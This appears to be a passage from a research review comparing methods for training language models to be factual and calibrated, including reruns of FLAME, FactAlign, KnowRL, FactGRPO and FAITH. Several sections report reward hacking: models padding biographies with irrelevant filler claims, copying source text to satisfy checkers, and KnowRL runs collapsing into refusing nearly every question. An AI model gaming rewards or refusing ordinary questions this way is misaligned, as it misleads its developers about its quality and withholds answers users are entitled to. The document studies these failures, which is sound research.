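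The pairs also raised accuracy by 15 points, which is surprising for training examples that differ only in confidence. The most likely cause is a cutoff, τ, that CURE applies after training. CURE drops every claim with a stated confidence below 0.8 and writes the final answer from the rest, so the cutoff removes more errors when the confidences better separate true claims from false ones. If the model were calibrated, at least 80% of the remaining claims would be true, but on biographies only about 66% were.

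A developer can change the cutoff, τ, at any time, but changing the training penalty, ε (the 0.6 in the factuality reward), requires training the model again. Liu and Wang tried six penalties from 0 to 1 and plotted accuracy against recall, measured on a benchmark with reference claims for each question. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best trade-offs, and raising τ at that penalty increased accuracy and lowered recall. At a penalty of 1, no claim can earn a positive reward, and the model became too cautious.

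### Separate updates within one training run

Training can also keep the two goals apart without CURE's stages. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) use GRPO to train both at once in mathematics and coding, where each answer has one confidence. They compute one advantage from correctness and apply it to the reasoning and answer tokens, then compute another from the confidence score and apply it to the confidence tokens.

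On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. Merging the two advantages again lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled calibration error to 0.258. So GRPO can train calibration, at least when each kind of token gets its own advantage.

Ma and colleagues also argue that the two goals conflict directly in an overconfident model. If the model is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, making the right ones more probable also raises its average confidence, which was already too high. Their argument is incomplete because they treat accuracy as fixed. Raising the model's accuracy also brings it closer to the stated confidence.

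Part of their success comes from comparing each confidence with a less noisy label, a blend of the answer's own label and the share of the group's rollouts that were right. If six of eight rollouts solve a problem, 0.75 is a much less noisy estimate of p than a single 0 or 1. Accuracy dropped to 58.7% without the group's share, and calibration error rose to 0.209 without the answer's own label. Long answers make this harder because only three of eight biographies may mention Brandt's university, so a trainer would have to match claims across rollouts before averaging.

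*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by computing confidence from token probabilities instead of scoring it as text. When a model writes "0.9", it has sampled that number from several it might have written, and the reward measures only how well the sampled number did. The paper's method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens for high and low confidence. At a fixed point after the answer, it divides the model's probability for the high-confidence token by the sum of the probabilities for both. This confidence varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can use the exact gradient of the squared error without comparing rollouts.

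Most models that write their confidence as text also use very few values. On mathematics, the trained text-based methods allowed 15 to 22 distinct confidence cutoffs, while CREDO allowed 372. The most confident half of CREDO's answers were 98.6% accurate, compared with 95.8% for the method of Ma and colleagues.

Fan and colleagues also tried replacing the confidence numbers that other trained models wrote with an average over the digits each model might have written. AUROC improved in every case, which confirms that sampling had added noise. Calibration error mostly stayed well above CREDO's, so how a model learns its confidence matters as well as how a program reads it.

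They tested one confidence per answer, but the idea suits long answers well. With a pair of reserved tokens after each claim, each confidence could be trained on its own claim's label, regardless of whether the other 19 claims happened to be correct. One remaining weakness is that the update is proportional to c(1 − c), which is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so a model that starts out almost certain of everything would correct itself slowly.

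### When only the final answer has a label

All of these methods need a label for each confidence. When Wu and colleagues trained step confidences from final-answer labels alone, they combined the confidences into one number, either the lowest confidence or the product of them all, and applied the Brier-type reward to that number.

Multiplying the confidences is correct if errors in different steps are independent and one error makes the answer wrong, but in practice wrong solutions often contain several related errors. If a wrong solution has ten steps, each marked 0.8, the product is 0.11 and the Brier loss is only about 0.01. The reward is therefore close to its best possible value for a wrong answer, even though a reader would see a confident 0.8 at every step.

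Taking the minimum exposes the problem, because the same solution then has a combined confidence of 0.8 and a loss of 0.64. To match the product's loss, the model has to give at least one step a confidence of 0.11, and its best choice is the step most likely to be wrong. The drawback is that the other nine confidences don't affect the reward as long as they stay above the lowest one.

With GPT-5 judging the individual steps, training with the minimum gave a step-level AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.741 for the product. For whole solutions, the product did better, with an AUROC of 0.883 compared with 0.863 for the minimum.

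Wu and colleagues also tried to get step confidences from PPO's value network, a second network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. It was very well calibrated for whole answers, but within a solution its prediction fell when the text reached a contradiction, well after the mistake that caused it. The network was estimating the chance of eventual success rather than the chance that the current step was correct.

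Some skill at judging confidence carried over from mathematics to SimpleQA's factual questions, but the model gave one confidence per answer, so this is weak evidence that step confidences would transfer to the claims in a biography. A biography also has no final answer that depends on all its claims. A trainer could label the whole text by whether it contains an error, but if each of 20 claims independently has a 90% chance of being true, the text is free of errors only 12% of the time, and the label doesn't show which claims are false.

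### Credit for individual tokens

When claim labels exist, the trainer can attach them to the words that state each claim. Ordinary GRPO doesn't do this. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors Qwen3-8B made when answering financial questions from supplied documents. Wrong tokens made up only 2.77% of an average response, but 94.7% of groups of eight rollouts contained at least one response with an error. If any error makes a response's reward 0, GRPO lowers the probability of the correct 97% of the response along with the wrong tokens.

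BALTO uses a language model to extract the claims in a response, check them against the documents and find the smallest part of each false claim that is wrong. If a response says revenue fell by 11.4% when it fell by a different amount, only the tokens of "11.4%" count as wrong. Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1. Each token in a supported claim gets N⁻/N⁺, the number of wrong tokens divided by the number of supported ones, and all other tokens get 0. In a response with 4 wrong tokens and 80 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05, so the advantages sum to zero. A response without errors produces no update, so the model isn't rewarded for padding it with safe facts.

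These numbers set a strict threshold for including a claim. A token in a claim with probability p of being right has an average advantage of 0.05p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.95. A fixed credit of 1 for supported tokens would lower the threshold to 0.5.

Li, Guo and colleagues tested several variations on the financial questions. Faithfulness is the share of responses with no unsupported claims, and informativeness measures how much information a response keeps from the untrained model's response.

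| Version | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced credit | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| No credit for supported tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Fixed credit of 0.3 | 40.6% | 62.4% |
| Fixed credit of 1 | 49.6% | 77.4% |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% |
| 20% of wrong tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% |
| 20% of supported tokens marked wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% |

Fixed credits made responses more informative but much less faithful, as expected from the lower thresholds. Oddly, a credit of 0.3 gave fewer faithful responses than a credit of 1. Removing the credit lowered both measures.

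Ordinary GRPO, with the share of correct claims as its reward, came closer to BALTO. It reached 91.7% faithfulness and 51.1% informativeness, so BALTO's advantage on these questions was mostly in keeping information. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, training with BALTO lowered the product of faithfulness and informativeness from 57.1% to 37.3%, because the responses lost more information than they gained in faithfulness.

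The last row of the table matters most for answers written from memory. Marking supported tokens as wrong did far more harm than missing errors, and a 20% rate of this mistake is realistic. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore rejected about 19% of the claims that annotators found supported. Checking claims was easier in BALTO because the relevant document was always available.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, try to limit the harm by giving unreliable labels less weight. They remove the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and run the checker again. If the score changes a lot, the verdict rested on that sentence and gets a high weight w. The tokens of a claim then get

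(1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|,

where A is the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage and r is the checker's score, from −1 for unsupported to +1 for supported. In a rollout with an advantage of +1, a claim with r = −0.8 and w = 0.7 gets −0.26, so training discourages that claim while reinforcing the text around it. Such reversals affected 10.7% of the passages that stated a fact.

The measured benefit is small. Across four sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 25.4 with the full method, and 24.4 both when all the claims in a sentence shared their credit and when every label had full weight. Most of the questions were short, which leaves less to gain from locating errors than in a biography.

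The reliability test also works poorly for invented details. If no evidence mentions Brandt's book on mosses, removing a sentence changes nothing, and the weight is only about 0.31 with Xie and colleagues' settings. In a rollout with an advantage of +1, a claim about the book with r = −1 would still get +0.38, so training would reinforce the invention.

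## How the methods compare when others rerun them

Most results come from researchers testing their own methods, each with a different base model, set of questions and checker. Two papers from 2026 compare several methods. In May, *Only Say What You Know* compared its own method, which uses no reward, with baseline models retrained using two factuality rewards. In October, Amatya and colleagues published reruns of five methods for making models more factual.

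### Five methods in their own setups

Amatya and colleagues chose two methods that learn from answers collected in advance and three that use reinforcement learning:

- FLAME uses DPO, with pairs of answers ranked by the share of their claims that evidence supports.
- FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad, and trains with a relative of DPO that doesn't need pairs.
- KnowRL uses GRPO on short questions, with credit for correct answers and for refusals.
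- FactGRPO is their name for the three-term reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they ran without the detail term, as in the released code.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, writes the estimate into the prompt and trains with PPO on short questions.

They first tried to repeat each paper's own experiment.

| Method | Result | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
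| FLAME | Biography precision, gain over ordinary DPO | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary DPO | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy, released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH | Mean precision gain on short questions | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

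None of the five methods' results were fully reproduced, but some of the failures are weak evidence against the methods. FLAME's developers never released their reward models, so Amatya and colleagues substituted others. When they reran FactAlign, they left out a set of general training data, and the original paper had also found a small drop in performance without that data. FactAlign's released model, however, beat its base model by 2.7 points.

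The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and updated a small add-on to the model (an adapter) instead of all its weights. The average reward rose from 0.704 to 0.718, but single batches varied by up to 0.9. The model had barely begun to learn from the reward, so this run can't show what the full training would do.

KnowRL's gain on SimpleQA did reproduce, but it is misleading because the score excludes questions the model refused to answer. Before training, the model refused 10% of 500 questions and answered nine correctly. Afterward, it refused 93% and answered two correctly. Its score still rose from about 2% to 5.7% because it attempted only 35 questions.

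### How KnowRL learns to refuse

KnowRL's correctness term gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt scores 3p − 1 on average, which is better than refusing only when p is above 2/3. On hard questions, the model therefore scores best on this term by refusing almost everything.

Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL with and without its initial supervised fine-tuning stage. They also tried both the settings in the KnowRL paper and those in the released code, where the learning rate is ten times higher. The table gives the share of questions the model refused during training.

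| Supervised stage | Settings | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Paper | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| No | Paper | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| Yes | Released code | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |
| No | Released code | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

They also found a bug in the released code that cut the number of facts reaching the factuality term by more than half. Fixing it didn't help, and the run with the fix ended with 98.3% refusals.

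They conclude that the collapse comes from the learning rate and the missing supervised stage. Those settings clearly matter, but the reward also favors refusal. The run that avoided collapse had an average total reward of about −0.64, while a model that always refused would earn at least 0, even if it broke the required format every time. The supervised stage and the low learning rate kept the model from always refusing during the run's 150 steps, but it might have learned to do so in a longer run.

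### One base model for all five

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method, using small adapters throughout, and checked the answers with VeriScore. For a second set of scores, a language model removed claims that didn't address the prompt. These are the results on 490 biographies, with K = 20 for F1:

| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1, relevant claims only |
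|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

No method produced a substantial improvement. FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1 is statistically significant when K is 20 but not when K is 23. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual prompts, the untrained model had an F1 of 0.500. Models trained with the four methods that still produced long answers scored between 0.478 and 0.500.

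On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, FactGRPO lowered accuracy from 41.6% to 23.1% and FAITH lowered it to 17.0%. These losses came from supervised fine-tuning, not the rewards. Accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% and 16.5%, respectively, before reinforcement learning began. KnowRL's poor precision on biographies also began during supervised fine-tuning.

For every method with a separate supervised fine-tuning stage, the next stage changed long-answer precision and F1 by less than three points. Amatya and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning had already fixed the format and length of the answers, leaving little for later training to change. The short runs could explain the small changes equally well, at least for FactGRPO.

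FAITH has the highest precision in the table because its answers are very short. Its supervised stage teaches the model to copy the brief reference answers of quiz questions, and the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. A model trained this way might answer a question about Hedda Brandt with "botanist", which is correct but nearly useless. Unlike precision, F1 penalizes answers that leave out this much.

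Precision for such short answers also depends on an arbitrary scoring choice. Many of FAITH's answers to the Alpaca-Fact prompts contain no claims, and Amatya and colleagues give those a precision of 0. Leaving them out would raise FAITH's precision on these prompts from 10.1% to 78.1%, above the untrained model's 61.8%.

### Filler claims

A filler claim is true but doesn't help answer the question. In their first FactGRPO run, which left out the relevance term by mistake, Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil and named some famous designers. The precision term, S/(1 + T), gave this answer 0.93. If the model had stopped after saying it had no information, the term would have been 0.

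When asked about a humorist named Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and received a reward of 0.84. The relevance term is too weak to prevent this, since losing the comparison with the untrained model's answer lowers the reward by only 0.1 points. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the run with the term included, the results hardly changed.

For each method that produced long answers, about two fifths of the biographies contained filler claims. Biographies with more filler received a higher FactGRPO reward. Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted.

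Their results show that the scoring rewards filler, but not that training produced more of it. Subtracting relevant supported claims from all supported claims leaves an average of 1.4 filler claims per biography for the untrained model and 1.1 for FactGRPO. On Alpaca-Fact, the averages are 4.0 and 4.4. FactGRPO was trained for a tenth of the intended time, so it may not have learned to exploit the reward yet. The falling win rates in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, where training ran to completion, are better evidence that models eventually learn to do so.

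Even these counts of filler are probably too high. In the human audit, 99% of the claims kept by the language model filter were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. Removing the claims it judged irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact, but the true effect of filler is likely smaller.

A model that answers from retrieved documents can also score well with a checker easily by copying sentences from them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that training with rewards for faithfulness to the sources leads models to copy, and that common defenses only move the problem elsewhere. Heavily copied answers tend to seem less useful to readers.

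### Learning from labels without a reward

*Only Say What You Know* observes that a model's reasoning contains both facts and guesses, and that both can end up in the answer after ordinary training. Its method trains the model to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer from the reliable steps.

Making the training examples takes four steps:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it as usual.
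2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and the step's score is the share of its claims that the search results support.
3. Steps that score at or above a threshold get the label "reliable", and those below it get "unreliable". Steps without checkable claims get a third label.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps, dropping or softening the rest without adding anything new.

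Suppose the model's reasoning about Hedda Brandt has one step about her university, which the search results support, and another that gets the year and subject of her first book wrong. The first step scores 1 and the second scores 0, so the rewritten biography keeps the university and leaves out the book.

The model then learns to imitate about 5,000 of these examples, including the labels. Once trained, it judges its own steps as it writes and needs no search. In a sample of 1,000 examples, rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 judged 96% of the rewritten answers to be fully supported by the original reasoning and answer.

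For smaller models, the paper adds a distillation stage. The small model writes an answer, and a larger model trained with the same method supplies better probabilities for each word, which the small model learns to match.

The two baselines are the three-term VeriScore reward and Binary RAR, Chen and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward. The table shows average F1, as a percentage, across five sets of long-answer questions.

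| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Reliability labels | Labels + distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 64.4 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 | – |

The rewards helped both Llama models and did little for the smaller Qwen models. Reliability labels did better than either reward on all five models. A fourth approach, training models to refuse when they were likely to be wrong, did far worse than no training. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's score to 24.2, since refusing a long question also leaves out all the facts the model would have gotten right.

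Separating precision from recall makes the rewards look weaker.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: precision / recall | Qwen3-8B: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 / 67.7 | 60.2 / 79.4 |
| VeriScore reward | 63.0 / 80.6 | 60.3 / 78.0 |
| Binary RAR | 62.6 / 81.0 | 62.7 / 76.2 |
| Reliability labels | 70.4 / 79.0 | 70.8 / 73.1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, neither reward made the claims more accurate. Both improved only recall, which is strange for Binary RAR because it doesn't reward extra detail. Llama doesn't normally reason before answering, so the researchers first taught it to. Any further training may then have helped it use that skill, which could explain the recall gains in both runs.

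Reliability labels raised precision on both models. They shortened Qwen3-8B's answers by 63%, but its recall fell much less than that cut would suggest. Most of the removed text evidently contained few correct details that counted toward the target.

### Whether a reward is necessary

Two further tests measured the effects of the labels and the rewritten answers separately. Llama-3.1-8B had an average F1 of 67.8 when trained on the rewritten answers without labels, about the same as with either reward. It scored 65.0 when trained on the original answers with labels, and 71.8 when trained on the rewritten answers with labels.

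In these runs, imitating answers that someone else had cleaned up worked as well as reinforcement learning, and labels on the reasoning added four points. The model also seems to use its labels. Its answers grew longer when the researchers changed some labels from unreliable to reliable, and shorter when they did the reverse.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to leave out its guesses without a reward, but the method still depends on a checker. A reward combines the checker's verdicts on an entire answer into one number, while this method shows the model which steps failed and what a better answer would look like. It also runs the checker only once on each example, which avoids most of the computation needed to check every rollout.

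Other results are similar. Most of the improvement in calibration that Band and colleagues reported came from their supervised stage. Liu and Wang also filter claims by confidence, and adding their factuality reward afterward raised accuracy on FactBench by only about two points.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to rewards, though. Neither reward baseline credited individual claims, as BALTO does, or trained confidence separately, as CURE does. The target answers for reliability labels were also written by GPT-5, a much stronger model. And the paper reports a learning rate and number of epochs for its own method but not for the reward baselines, so it is hard to tell how well the researchers tuned those baselines.

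The threshold for counting a step as reliable also gives the method an advantage on this metric. Of the five values tested, 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best F1, and the researchers suggest 0.4 for general use. A step with one true claim and one false claim scores 0.5, so it counts as reliable. This is lenient for a method meant to avoid errors, but it suits F1, which has a low threshold for including a claim until the answer reaches its target. The published threshold test also used three of the five question sets in the main results.

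For obscure facts, searching helps far more than any of this training. Training with reliability labels raised Qwen3-8B's score on biographies from 39.9 to 49.7. Giving the untrained model retrieved documents raised it to 84.4, and combining the training with retrieval raised it to 86.5.

### Why the reruns disagree

The results for the VeriScore reward in *Only Say What You Know* and in the rerun by Amatya and colleagues differ almost entirely in recall. On Llama-3.1-8B, the reward raised average F1 by 6.4 points in the first paper but by only about 1 point on each long-answer set in the second. Precision changed little in either paper. It rose by 0.1 points in the first, and in the second it fell by 0.9 on biographies and rose by 0.6 on Alpaca-Fact. Neither paper found a precision gain close to the 23-point average in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

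Short training explains much of the gap for Amatya and colleagues, and it might also explain the results for Binary RAR. Those results can be compared directly because Chen and colleagues and *Only Say What You Know* both trained Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues raised the share of correct claims in biographies from about 29% to 63%, while in *Only Say What You Know* it went from 30.7% to 29.6%. The models started at nearly the same level, so the different results most likely come from some difference in the training, such as its length, the strength of the drift penalty or the documents given to the verifier.

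Scores before training don't always match so well. For untrained Llama-3.1-8B, VeriScore precision on biographies was 25.9% in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, about 35% in Amatya and colleagues' paper, and 41.4% in *Only Say What You Know*. These papers used different prompts and different models to check the claims, and the last one also taught Llama to reason. The 15-point spread is larger than most gains from training, so scores from one paper can't serve as a baseline for another.

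F1 scores also vary with K, which is usually the median number of claims in the answers being compared. When Amatya and colleagues recalculated the untrained model's F1 on the same biographies, it was 0.442 at K = 5 and 0.331 at K = 29. Adding a few models whose answers contain more claims can therefore raise K and lower every model's score.

The evidence used to check claims can reverse a ranking. FactGRPO's biographies were slightly less precise than the untrained model's when checked against web search results, but significantly more precise when Amatya and colleagues checked the same claims against Wikipedia.

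The results also depend on which model grades the answers. *From Refuse to Richness* trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its version of the three-term reward, then had two language models grade the same answers. Google's Gemini judged 15.6% of the biographies written from memory to be fully supported, while GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, judged 41.4% to be fully supported.

That paper also suggests that the reward's effect depends on the kind of question. When the prompt included a source document, Gemini judged 46% of Qwen3-4B's answers fully supported before training with the same reward and 76% after. The reward didn't help with biographies written from memory. Training with a reward can make a model stay close to a document much more easily than it can add facts the model lacks.

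### Comparisons still missing

None of the rewards in these reruns scores a stated confidence. The reruns test whether training makes answers more accurate, but not whether other researchers could reproduce the calibration gains from LoVeC, CURE or the reader-based reward of Band and colleagues.

The most useful missing experiment would compare scoring rules claim by claim on open-ended answers. Zhang and colleagues came closest, and found that the log reward beat the quadratic and linear ones. But they scored whole sentences, used graded labels, which favor the linear reward, and tested one model on one dataset.

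Experiments on short answers give a different ranking. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models with three random seeds per setting and found little difference between the Brier and log scores. The Brier score clearly beat a linear score on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, where it lowered the area under the risk–coverage curve by 0.135 for the smaller model. This measure averages the error rate as the model goes from answering only the questions it is most confident about to answering all of them, so lower is better.

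*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scoring rules as rewards, including some that put most of their weight on a chosen range of probabilities. Choosing among these rules is similar to choosing between different kinds of readers, but the model in this study forecasts single events and can't choose which claims to make.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that, on practical question sets, models exploit some rewards that combine correctness and confidence. A long answer gives the model more room to do this, so a scoring rule that gives the best calibration on fixed questions might produce the least informative biographies.

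A fair test would start every run from the same model and change only the scoring rule. It would need several runs per rule, since a difference as small as the one between the Brier and log scores could easily be chance. It should also report the number of relevant supported claims beside the calibration measures, because otherwise a model could score best with a three-word answer, as FAITH did on precision. People should also check a sample of the labels.
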